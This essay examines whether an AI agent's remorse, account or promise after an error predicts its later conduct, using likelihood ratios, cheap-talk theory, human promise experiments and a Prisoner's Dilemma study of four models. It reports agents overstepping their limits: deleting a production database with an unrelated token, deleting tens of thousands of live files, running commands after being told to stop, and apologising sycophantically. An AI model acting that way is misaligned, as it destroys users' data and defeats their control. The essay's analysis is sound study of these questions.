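# Whether an AI agent's remorse or promise after an error says anything about what it will do next

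## Apologies by AI agents and how to weigh them as evidence

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. After a serious mistake, an agent often writes what a contrite employee might write. It admits the error, lists the instructions it broke and may promise not to do it again. Occasionally, an agent says it would do the same thing again. Anyone deciding whether to keep using the agent has reason to ask whether these statements are evidence of how it will behave later.

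One widely read example comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the live production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment (a test version of the system) when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete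 volumes. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and a single request from the agent deleted the data in nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent's reply opened with what looks like one of the project's own rules, an order in capitals never to guess. The agent admitted that it had guessed, by assuming without checking that the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program developers use to track versions of their files, and added that deleting a database volume was far worse than anything mentioned in that rule. It then listed its errors: it had guessed, run a destructive action that nobody requested, failed to understand the action before taking it, and not read Railway's documentation.

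PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the weekend helping customers piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then stepped in, and his team restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any of their own, and that the agent's request had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

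In September 2026 another agent admitted an error before anyone asked. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), its instructions were to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy called the mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions. Junctions look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files.

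According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement to clear out the old copy. The new script left the junctions intact but followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218 were live work, by the developer's estimate. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. After the script finished, the agent addressed the developer by name, asked him to stop and read, and wrote *'I broke something'*, which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline.

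In November, a Claude agent asked to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Dropbox later restored the files. The agent blamed the deletion on "my own carelessness", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

### Four kinds of statement

The press called most of these messages "apologies" or "confessions". They are easier to weigh if we separate the four things such a message can contain: an account of what happened, an expression of remorse, a promise, and a forecast.

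An account describes the actions and their causes, and it can come without an apology or a promise. Willison (2025) quotes one from Claude after a Claude Code agent had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude read the log and identified the deletion command and the stray characters at its end, which stood for the user's entire home directory. It called the finding "really bad" but expressed no regret and made no promise. It referred to the agent that had run the command in the third person and worked from the log, as an outside engineer could have. An account may be wrong, as a Replit coding agent's was after it deleted a database in 2025, and Futurism cautioned that Crane's version of the PocketOS deletion leans heavily on the agent's own diagnosis.

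An AI agent's apology can be as short as "Sorry, typo", the response reported in August 2026 by Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. Whether an agent feels anything when it writes such words is an open question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* said that the PocketOS statement reads like a confession, but that the system generates text from patterns and does not truly understand the consequences of its actions. That may be right, but an apology helps predict behavior only if agents that apologize go on to behave differently from agents that do not. An agent's feelings would not settle that, since a person can feel very guilty and relapse within a week, and a thermostat can be very reliable without feeling anything.

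An AI agent makes a promise when it commits to a later action ("I will ask before I delete anything") and a forecast when it says what it would actually do ("I would do it again"). The two can conflict. An agent might promise to check every deletion but accurately forecast that it would skip the check on a long task with a persistent error.

Only promises and forecasts are directly about the future, and the best-known confession, the PocketOS text, contains neither. In the text as Crane reproduced it, the agent gives an account of its error and reproaches itself a good deal, but doesn't say it will act differently. The words that reporters quoted from the September message contain no promise or forecast either. Readers probably infer a promise, because a colleague who writes out every rule they broke normally means that they will keep those rules from now on. Accounts and remorse may still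 be indirect evidence about later conduct. For example, a correct diagnosis of an error would be a good sign if agents that make one also tend to avoid the error afterwards, but that correlation has to be checked.

### What a later action depends on

A language model produces text, including commands, one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and on the context, which is all the text the model receives as input at that step. The context includes the user's instructions, any standing rules, the results of earlier commands and whatever the model has already written. A session is one continuous conversation or task with a shared context. A new session begins without the old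 context, except for anything put into saved memory, which consists of notes or rules stored outside the model that the software loads into the context later. The model's tools and permissions determine what its commands can do.

Nothing that a user or an agent writes in a conversation, including an apology, changes the model's weights, so unless someone switched the model in between, the confession at PocketOS came from the same weights as the deletion. The model that apologises also may not be the one that acts next. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covered another incident from August 2026, in which an automatic switch to a different model, Opus 4.8, preceded the destructive command. If one model makes a promise and another takes the next action, even a promise that perfectly predicts the first model's behaviour is about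 the wrong model.

Once an agent has written an apology, the apology becomes part of the context that shapes everything it does for the rest of the session. This is the most plausible way for a promise to have some effect, but the size of the effect is hard to guess. The PocketOS agent was already operating under the rules it later recited when it prepared the deletion, and they did not prevent it. A promise to keep those rules adds a second copy of much the same text to the context. The second copy may help because it is more recent and sits next to a vivid example of what went wrong. However, a recent acknowledgement did not stop the agent in a Cursor case from December 2025, which Crane also cites. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands.

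An agent's account of its error can affect what it does next if it adds new information. The Claude Code agent in September already had an instruction to leave the live files alone, so a promise to do so would have added little. Its context lacked the fact that 614 of the folders were junctions. A correct account of the error puts that fact in the context, where the agent can use it for the rest of the session. A plain diagnosis may therefore do more for later behaviour than any amount of contrition, at least when the error came from missing information about the setting.

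The apology drops out of the agent's context when the session ends. Saved memory can carry it over, but only if the agent or the user writes something there; typing "I will remember this" into a conversation stores nothing. A saved promise comes back as another line of text among the standing rules, and the PocketOS agent already had text of that kind in its context when it erred.

An agent's tools and permissions also stay the same until a person changes them. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, where previously they had taken effect immediately. An agent with the same weights and habits would do less lasting damage there today because of that change, not because of the confession.

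Chance also affects whether an agent errs. The software draws each piece of text at random, so an agent put back at the same point many times will err in some runs and not in others. The share of runs in which it errs is its recurrence rate for that kind of situation. An agent with a recurrence rate of 5% and one with a rate of 95% could both delete a database and then write the same apology.

The situation will also differ next time. Ten repair tasks went cleanly before the September deletion, but only the eleventh required clearing out a folder full of junctions. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026) describes a similar contrast from February 2026, when Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the assistant OpenClaw on two inboxes. It worked correctly on a test inbox, then deleted and archived hundreds of messages in her real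 one despite her commands to stop.

This leaves two ways an apology could be connected to what an agent does later. It could change the agent's behavior by being in the context when the agent next acts. Or it could be evidence of something that would be true of the agent even without the apology, as a cough is evidence of an infection but doesn't affect its course. In a new session with no saved memory, only the second is possible.

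### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much an agent's apology or promise should change one's estimate of the risk that it will repeat an error. It is the rate at which agents that will not repeat the error make such a statement, divided by the rate among agents that will.

likelihood ratio = P(statement | will not repeat) / P(statement | will repeat)

Multiplying this ratio by the agent's prior odds of not repeating the error gives the odds after its statement. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

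Suppose 1,000 hypothetical agents have each made an error, and 300 of them will repeat it in the same kind of situation. Before any of them responds to the error, the chance that a given agent will repeat it is 30%. Now suppose 99% of the repeaters and 99% of the others promise not to repeat it. That is 297 of the 300 repeaters and 693 of the other 700. Of the 990 agents that promised, 297 will repeat the error, which is still 30%. Because both groups promise equally often, a promise here gives the user no evidence about what the agent will do, however fluent, specific or moving it is.

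Suppose instead that 90% of the agents that will not repeat the error promise, against 60% of those that will, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Out of 1,000 agents, 630 non-repeaters and 180 repeaters promise, so about 22% of the agents that promise will repeat the error. A user would be wrong to ignore this evidence, but it is rather modest. Lowering the risk from 30% to 1% would require a ratio of about 42, so if 90% of the non-repeaters promised, only about 2% of the repeaters could.

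In the same example, the absence of a promise is stronger evidence than a promise. Of the 190 agents that made no promise, 120 (63%) will repeat the error. An agent's prediction that it will repeat the error could be similarly informative. If 10% of repeaters and 2% of non-repeaters wrote "I would do it again", an agent that wrote it would have a 68% chance of repeating the error. When nearly every agent offers reassurance, most of the information, if there is any, comes from the few that don't.

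If an agent's remorse, list of broken rules and promise always arrive together, they count as one piece of evidence, and a ratio of 1.5 again brings 30% down to 22%. Applying a separate ratio of 1.5 to each would bring it down to about 11%. This is valid only if the statements are independent within each group, and in practice one message tends to contain all three.

The ratio also depends on which agents are being compared. Across different models, a promise might distinguish careful models from careless ones. Runs of a single model all use the same weights, so a promise can distinguish the runs that will end badly only if it reflects or changes something in the context.

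The weight of a statement as evidence also depends on whether the user prompted it. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data when the deletion was already plain to see. If nearly any agent would confess in response to that question, the likelihood ratio for the confession is close to 1. The September message was unprompted, and agents may well differ more in whether they volunteer bad news than in how they answer an accusation. But volunteering bad news is most directly evidence that an agent will report damage next time, and much weaker evidence about whether it will check where a folder leads before emptying it. Such reports are useful, but they can come too late to prevent damage. At PocketOS the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and in September the script had already finished when the agent spoke up.

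None of these incidents provides the two percentages needed for the calculation. Each involves one agent and one message, with no record of what that agent did when it next faced the same choice.

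## Three views of what an agent's remorse or promise is worth

People who comment on confessions like the one from PocketOS tend to take one of three positions. On the no-evidence view, an agent's remorse and promises tell a user nothing about what it will do later, and the user should ignore them. On the weak-evidence view, they should slightly change the user's estimate of the risk. On the change view, an agent's words matter only if they change something its next action depends on, such as a saved rule or a permission.

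The likelihood ratio is 1 on the no-evidence view and somewhat above 1 on the weak-evidence view. The change view is about causes, so someone who holds it can accept either figure.

### The no-evidence view

Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* took this view within days of the PocketOS deletion, arguing that a chatbot cannot confess to anything and that people who have just seen one play a part in a major mistake should not expect it to assign the blame accurately. It added that such a forceful confession would, if anything, raise the worry that the user was at fault.

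An agent gives up nothing by apologising. It often apologises on request, as one did at PocketOS, and its contrite manner comes partly from training. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to that research, language models often apologise superficially or reverse a stated position just to satisfy the user's latest feedback. If training gave a model this habit in general, the model is as inclined to apologise in runs where it will repeat the error as in runs where it won't.

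Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified by the listener. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a job applicant, Sally, to explain when such messages fail. An employer wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, but only Sally knows her ability. If the demanding job pays better and her performance is hard to monitor, she wants that job whatever her ability. She will therefore claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

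The same thing can happen with agents that have just deleted something. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such agents, 700 are careful and will not repeat the error, while 300 are careless and will. Each agent can promise to be careful or stay silent, and the user then decides whether to restore its access. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff first and the user's second.

| | User restores access | User withholds access |
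|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Careless agent | 2, −9 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the user restores access to every agent that promises. A careful agent promises and gets 2. A careless agent would get 0 by staying silent and 2 by promising, so it promises too. All 1,000 agents then promise, and a user who still trusts promises gains 700 from the careful agents and loses 2,700 to the careless ones. The user does better by withholding access from all of them. This also hurts the careful agents, who have no message that the careless ones cannot copy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general result that if the sender always wants the listener to take the same action, the messages are uninformative in every equilibrium.

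The usual objection is that cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Suppose Sally would find the demanding job too stressful if her ability were low, and the undemanding job boring if it were high. She then has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her.

When the interests of an informed sender and a receiver partly align, the sender's messages are honest but vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender will then report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose an agent knows its own reliability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user grants it autonomy equal to the reliability the user expects, but the agent wants 0.1 more than its actual reliability. Exact reports would not be credible, because every agent would exaggerate a little.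 But the agent can credibly report whether its reliability is above or below 0.3, and the user then grants 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so agents below 0.3 prefer the lower grant and agents above it prefer the higher one. If the agent wanted 0.25 more than its actual reliability, even this two-way report would not be credible.

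An agent has no salary or career to protect, so its interests aren't obvious. The closest equivalent is probably the score its responses received in training, because training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. Reading an apology doesn't reveal whether the agent will keep its promise a week later in another session, so a person or program that scores the apology this way can rate a promise the agent will break as highly as one it will keep. The agent is then in the same position as the Sally who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability.

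Interests are better aligned when an agent gives an account of its error, because a developer can compare the account with the log and reward accuracy. They may also be aligned for simple statements about coordination. Farrell and Rabin describe two people who want to eat together, one of whom says which restaurant she is going to. They call her statement self-signaling because she wants the other person to believe it only if it is true, and self-committing because she has a reason to go there if he believes it. An agent's statement that it will put the backup in a certain folder is similar, because it helps the task only if it is true. But "I will never delete anything without asking" is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. A careless agent gains as much as a careful one from a user who believes it, and the user's belief gives the agent no new reason to ask. So the objection holds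 for some of what an agent writes after an error, but mostly not for promises to be careful.

The no-evidence view has a different weakness. It relies on cheap-talk theory, which describes a speaker who knows the truth and chooses words to get something, and a language model may not fit that description. If the promise is instead a trained reflex, it is worthless as evidence only if agents that will repeat the error promise in the same way as agents that won't. Those that will repeat it might promise slightly less often, or in vaguer terms, without any strategy. The likelihood ratio would then be above 1, and the only way to measure it would be to count promises and later errors.

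### The weak-evidence view

The same weights produce a model's statements and its actions, so training that affects one may affect the other. For example, training that makes a model cautious about deletion could make it more likely both to ask before deleting and to say that it will ask. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) call this common-cause coupling in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They distinguish it from context priming, where a model acts in line with its earlier statement only because that statement is still in its context. Common-cause coupling would make a promise informative even about a new session that doesn't contain the promise.

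Developers can also train a model to be honest by scoring its self-reports against its logs and rewarding accuracy. A model trained this way might still be wrong about what it will do next, but its training would have pushed its forecasts at least somewhat toward accuracy.

The same weights produced both the PocketOS confession and the deletion, so a common source doesn't guarantee that words and actions agree. But the words can still be weak evidence if the models or situations that produce safer actions also tend to produce different words. A more serious problem for this view is training that changes only the words. A developer could teach a model to apologise well without making it any less likely to delete a database, and the apology would then be evidence only of that training.

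#### Promises between people

Many promises between people are also non-binding, yet people often keep them. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this in *Promises and Partnership* with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out of a partnership, which gave each player $5, or join it and rely on player B. If A joined, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A a 5/6 chance of $12. A selfish B would never roll. In some sessions, B could first write A a message in B's own words.

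Of the 48 B players who promised to roll, 38 did (79%). Of the 43 who sent another kind of message or none, 14 did (33%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.9, so a promise would lower an estimated 30% risk of bad conduct to 13%. But this ratio pools two versions of the game. It was 1.5 when staying out paid each player $5 and 5.2 when staying out paid $7. The groups had only about 20 players each, but such a large difference is a reason not to apply the pooled ratio to other settings.

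Charness and Dufwenberg then made promising easier in *Broken Promises* (2008). B could not write a message but could hand over either a printed promise to roll or a blank sheet. Of 48 players, 41 promised (85%), compared with 57% when players had to come up with the promise themselves. Of the 41, 25 kept their word (61%). Both players cooperated in 29% of pairs, close to the 25% expected without messages and well below the 50% with free-form messages. The likelihood ratio was only about 1.1. An agent's stock promise is probably closer to the printed sheet than to a message written for the occasion, even if the agent's wording is more elaborate.

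In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated two reasons for keeping a promise, which are that people dislike breaking their word and that they dislike disappointing someone who expects something. In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs before learning which of them would decide how to split the money. The decider had the same choice as player B, but in euros. Half of the deciders then got a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier messages, but the partners did not know. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else therefore expected as much as the original partner would have.

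Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they kept their original partner, compared with 52% for those who had made no promise. With a new partner, only 54% of those who had promised rolled, even when the new partner had received the same promise from someone else. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word, and that their partners' expectations cannot explain this preference.

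The table converts these results into likelihood ratios and shows what each would do to a 30% risk.

| Experiment | Cooperated after promising | Cooperated without promising | Likelihood ratio | A 30% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, own words | 38 of 48 (79%) | 14 of 43 (33%) | 2.9 | 13% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, printed sheet | 25 of 41 (61%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1.1 | 28% |
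| Vanberg, same partner | 227 of 309 (73%) | 39 of 75 (52%) | 1.2 | 26% |
| Vanberg, new partner | 158 of 294 (54%) | 49 of 90 (54%) | 1.0 | 30% |

The last row is a problem for the weak-evidence view. If promises mainly came from cooperative people, promisers should also have treated new partners better than non-promisers did, but they did not. In this experiment, a promise seems to have created an obligation to one person without revealing much about the promiser's character. An agent that starts a new session with another user, with nothing in saved memory, may be more like a decider with a new partner. It is even less able to act on an earlier promise, because Vanberg's deciders could remember theirs.

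#### Intentions

Psychologists have also compared what people say they intend to do with what they later do. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.47 from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. If half of a group intend to do something and half end up doing it, a correlation of 0.47 implies that about 74% of those who intend to do it follow through, while 26% of the rest do it anyway. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, enough to lower a 30% risk to 13%.

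Broad personality traits predict particular actions less well, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.20 gives a ratio of 1.5 and lowers the risk to only 22%. Intentions probably predict better because questions about them specify an action, a target, a setting and a time. By analogy, "I will list what is on a volume before I delete it" deserves more attention than "I will be more careful". However, people in such studies usually haven't recently harmed the person questioning them. Someone who has to win back a listener's trust has a stronger motive to state good intentions, and an agent whose training rewarded reassuring answers is also more likely to state them.

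#### Costly apologies

People can make an apology more credible by giving something up to make it. In a column for VoxEU, the economist Benjamin Ho recommended apologising with flowers, the more expensive the better. He wrote that "It wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective apology because the speaker gives up the least by saying it.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked out how much such an apology must cost. An offender has gained a benefit bₑ from wronging someone. A sincere offender wants the relationship to continue and expects a benefit b꜀ from each further round of cooperation, while an exploitative one only wants to take advantage again. After each round, the relationship continues with probability w, so the expected number of future rounds is w/(1 − w). A cost a separates the two kinds of offender if

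bₑ < a < b꜀ × w/(1 − w)

Suppose the offence brought in 10, each cooperative round is worth 4 and the chance of another round, w, is 0.9. The sincere offender can expect nine more rounds, worth 36, so an apology that costs between 10 and 36 is worth making only for a sincere offender. If w is 0.5, the future is worth only 4, and no cost can separate sincere offenders from insincere ones. This fits the theory in *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012), which predicts more apologies in long relationships, early in relationships and between well-matched partners.

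Ohtsubo and Watanabe then ran three experiments to see whether people consider what a wrongdoer gives up to apologise. In one, participants imagined a wrongdoer who did or did not bring a gift. In another, the wrongdoer went to some inconvenience to apologise, for example by cancelling a shift at a part-time job. In the third, a fictitious partner gave participants 200 of 1,000 yen and then sent an apology, either free or for a fee that the participants did not receive. In all three, participants rated the apology as more sincere when it involved the gift, inconvenience or fee. In the third, they also tended not to complain about the split after an apology sent for a fee.

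These experiments measured how people judge an apology, not whether the person who apologised behaves better afterwards. Listeners are not always so discerning, and Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note in *Explaining Cheap Signals and Trust Re-Extension* that strangers known to have breached trust often win it back with easily made promises and apologies. Halperin, Ho and colleagues, in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon, and repeated apologies could do more harm than sending none. The study tracked what customers did next and did not measure whether later rides were on time.

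An agent has little it can sacrifice to back up an apology. If it writes a long one, the user pays for the extra text and spends time reading it. The agent also has no stake in a relationship that would make a sacrifice worthwhile. It could give up an access token that it needs for other work, which might look like a sacrifice, but the user would be safer mainly because the token was gone.

#### Remorse after a crime

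A prisoner who expresses remorse at a parole hearing is in some ways closer to a confessing agent than a student who makes a promise in a laboratory is. The offence has already happened, the listener decides how much freedom to restore, and anyone who wants to be released has a reason to appear sorry. Parole boards therefore face the same problem as the user in the cheap-talk example. A test of whether remorse predicts reoffending would have to compare prisoners who expressed it with prisoners with similar records who didn't. It would also have to account for treatment, restitution and good conduct in prison, which often accompany remorse and might predict reoffending by themselves.

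Even if prisoners' remorse strongly predicted their later behaviour, the finding would be hard to apply to agents. A parole board can watch for months to see whether a prisoner's behaviour matches the remorse, while an agent can produce its entire display of remorse in a few seconds. A prisoner also remembers the hearing afterwards, whereas an agent may not remember the exchange in which it expressed remorse.

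#### Which human reasons apply to an agent

People keep promises partly out of guilt. In the model Charness and Dufwenberg tested, player B feels guilty about giving player A less than B thinks A expects. B gets $14 for refusing to roll and $10 for rolling. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at τ, then B thinks A expects $10τ. Guilt lowers the value of refusing by $10γτ, where γ is B's sensitivity to guilt, so B rolls if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10. With γ at 0.6 and τ at 0.5, refusing is worth $11 to B, so B refuses. A promise that raises τ to 0.8 lowers that value to $9.20, and B rolls.

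Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything like guilt. But its training text contains many people who make promises and then act on them, and a model that learned this pattern might act consistently with a promise in its context without feeling guilty. This requires the context to include the promise, or at least something that reminds the model of it. A person can remember a promise unaided, but an agent in a new session depends on saved memory, so it could still be disposed to keep promises and yet have no record of the one it made.

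Reputation seems less important than one might expect. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out concern about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which suggests that internal motives were enough to produce them. An agent's lack of a personal reputation therefore doesn't settle whether its promise is worth anything. The more important lack may be of an internal motive that lasts beyond the conversation.

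Sanctions can make even a formulaic promise more effective. Charness and Dufwenberg describe an experiment on contributions to a shared fund in which ready-made promises worked much less well than free-form messages, except when players could punish broken promises. A user can punish an agent by cancelling the subscription or taking away its access, but this doesn't change the agent's weights. A developer could change them by using the incident in later training, but that would affect a future version of the model, not the one that made the promise.

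The reasons for trusting a person's promise apply to an agent mostly within a session, while the promise is still in its context. Across sessions, the weak-evidence view depends on the promise and the later behavior having a common cause, and the human experiments support that view less than their headline results suggest.

### The change view

On the change view, people should ask what will be different the next time an agent faces the same situation, and not spend much time on whether it means what it says. A promise might lead someone to save a rule, correct a misleading prompt, add a confirmation step or remove a permission. If it leads to no such change and the session ends, the next agent to do the task will be in the same position as the last one.

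*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, lists twelve components of an apology. They include "reform", a stated resolve not to repeat the offence, and "demonstration", which means following through. In the paper's example, a café server who was looking at a phone spills coffee on a customer's book. The server offers reform by saying that the phone will stay out of the way from now on, and demonstration by putting it away and replacing the book.

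Harland and colleagues value apologies more than proponents of the change view do. They think an apology can comfort the injured person, reaffirm a standard of behaviour, and supply information that helps the person decide how far to trust the system. Proponents of the change view can accept that all of this is useful to the user, but comfort doesn't reduce the risk of another deletion, and the information reduces it only when someone acts on it. Ufeoshi and colleagues mention an earlier framework by Harland's group in which an agent identifies its undesirable behaviour, apologises and then adapts to the user's preferences. The adaptation could work just as well without the apology.

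Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion is close to the change view in practice. It now delays volume deletions by 48 hours, which protects customers from mistakes by human engineers and by agents, whether or not the agent expresses remorse.

If the change view is right, a promise is closer to an instruction than to testimony. Its value then depends less on whether the agent is honest and well informed than on whether the promise reaches the right reader, is clear enough to follow, and is enforced. If an agent writes "I will check where each folder leads before I empty it" and the user saves this as a rule, the rule could be useful even if the agent had no idea whether it would comply. The user should get much the same result by typing the rule themselves, without any apology from the agent. "I am deeply sorry and will be more careful" makes a poor rule, however honest it is, because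 it doesn't specify anything to do.

The changes differ in how much they rely on the agent to comply. The agent may disregard a saved rule, as happened at PocketOS. A corrected prompt can do more if the error came from missing or misleading information, as it did in September's deletion. Removing the permission to delete live files would have protected them even if the agent had ignored the correction. In terms of cheap talk, the promise then no longer has to be self-committing, because the tools prevent the agent from breaking it.

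On the change view, an agent's account of its error can also be useful whether or not it expresses remorse. An engineer who reads that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes can replace the token within minutes. But a false account could lead the engineer to fix the wrong thing, so the danger would remain while everyone felt reassured.

One objection to the change view is that nobody can write a rule or remove a permission for every possible error. An agent that can do useful work on a live database can also damage it, and users need some idea of how the agent will behave in situations that no rule covers. If what it says after an error contains even a little information about that, adopting the change view seems to mean ignoring it.

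This objection is fair, but it mostly shows that rules and permissions are not enough, without showing that promises can fill the gap. A promise made after an error usually concerns that error, while the user is worried about situations nobody has thought of yet. For those, a record of what the agent has done in many varied situations would be much better evidence than a statement about one. People who hold the change view can also accept that a promise may steer the rest of a session without anyone saving it, because it changes the context. They would count this as another change and ask how long it lasts.

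### Where the views part

Experiments can settle much of this disagreement. The most direct test is whether agents that later repeat an error apologize and promise differently from agents that don't. If both groups promise equally often and in the same terms, the no-evidence view is right about promises. A modest difference between the groups would support the weak-evidence view, provided it also appears when the promise is absent from the agent's later context. If the difference appears only when the promise is present, the promise may be acting as an instruction, as the change view suggests.

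The value of a promise also depends on whether the model can predict its own behaviour. An honest agent could still make a useless forecast if it has no access to how often it makes a certain error. The weak-evidence view is much stronger if models can predict their own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information could, and hard to defend if a model's forecast is only a guess about what a well-behaved assistant would do.

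Under the change view, a promise's value depends on whether anything from it carries over to the next task and affects what the agent does there. A saved promise that the software never loads is no better than a forgotten one, and a rule that the software loads but the agent ignores is only slightly better. If saved rules reliably prevent repeated errors, a promise is worth saving for the rule it contains. Otherwise, promises have little value under this view, though limiting the agent's permissions still makes sense.

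Whether the agent's account of its error is true matters to all three views. A true account could justify a repair even if the agent's promises were worthless. It would also support the weak-evidence view by giving some reason to think that self-reports reflect what happened during the agent's run. A false account would undermine both uses, and if it were fluent, people might not notice the problem until the agent deleted something again.

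## Whether apologies and promises go with better conduct

To choose between the three views, someone has to record what agents say after an error and what they do at the next opportunity. Ufeoshi and colleagues came close to this between August and October 2026, with a game instead of a live database. In their game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine how many penalty points each gets. In the standard version, both get 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. A player always saves points by defecting, but two defectors each get more points than two cooperators.

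Instead of playing the first round, each agent read a prompt describing its outcome, for example that the agent had defected while its opponent cooperated. The runs under comparison therefore all started from the same offence. The agent then chose whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. In a second prompt, it saw both agents' decisions and messages and was asked for its next move. Every agent played against a copy of its own model. The experiment produced 8,640 records from four models: Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Apologising carried no penalty in all but 480 of these records.

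The table shows how often each model cooperated on its next move after a free apology and after none.

| Model | First round, as the prompt described it | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only Claude defected | 0.73 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both defected | 0.79 | 0.51 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the opponent defected | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
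| Mistral Large 3 | Both defected | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | Only GPT-5.5 defected | 0.96 | too few runs | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only Gemini defected | 0.99 | too few runs | none |

The odds ratio is the odds of cooperation with an apology divided by the odds without one. For Claude after its own defection, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, with an apology and 0.41/0.59, or about 0.69, without one, which gives a ratio of 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that cooperation was equally common with and without an apology.

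This figure is larger than the likelihood ratio of an apology because it also counts how much the absence of an apology lowers the chance of cooperation. To separate the two effects, we need to know how often Claude apologised. If it apologised in half of the runs, it would cooperate in 57% of all runs, and an apology would raise that forecast to 73%, a likelihood ratio of about 2. That is real evidence, and the best support for the weak-evidence view in these experiments, but it still leaves a 27% chance that Claude defects again straight after apologising.

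After mutual defection, Mistral defected again in 51% of the runs in which it apologised and in 6% of those in which it did not. When it declined to apologise and gave "no responsibility" as its reason, both players usually went on to cooperate.

So an apology has no fixed value as evidence across agents. Even within one model, the link between apologising and cooperating changed direction. When the prompt told Claude that only the opponent had defected, the runs in which Claude apologised anyway were less cooperative than the others. A user would need figures for the same model in the same kind of situation to know whether an apology is reassuring.

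GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and then nearly always cooperated. Their apologies don't help predict the next move, because they apologised whether or not they then cooperated. Someone who knows that GPT-5.5 cooperated in 96% of runs would expect that rate with or without reading the apology, and couldn't use the apology to identify the other 4%.

An apology would also not help a reader predict a model's conduct without knowing which of these models had written it. Mistral apologised after its own defection in about nine runs out of ten, almost as often as GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but it cooperated in only 48% of the runs in which it apologised.

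#### What could explain the pattern

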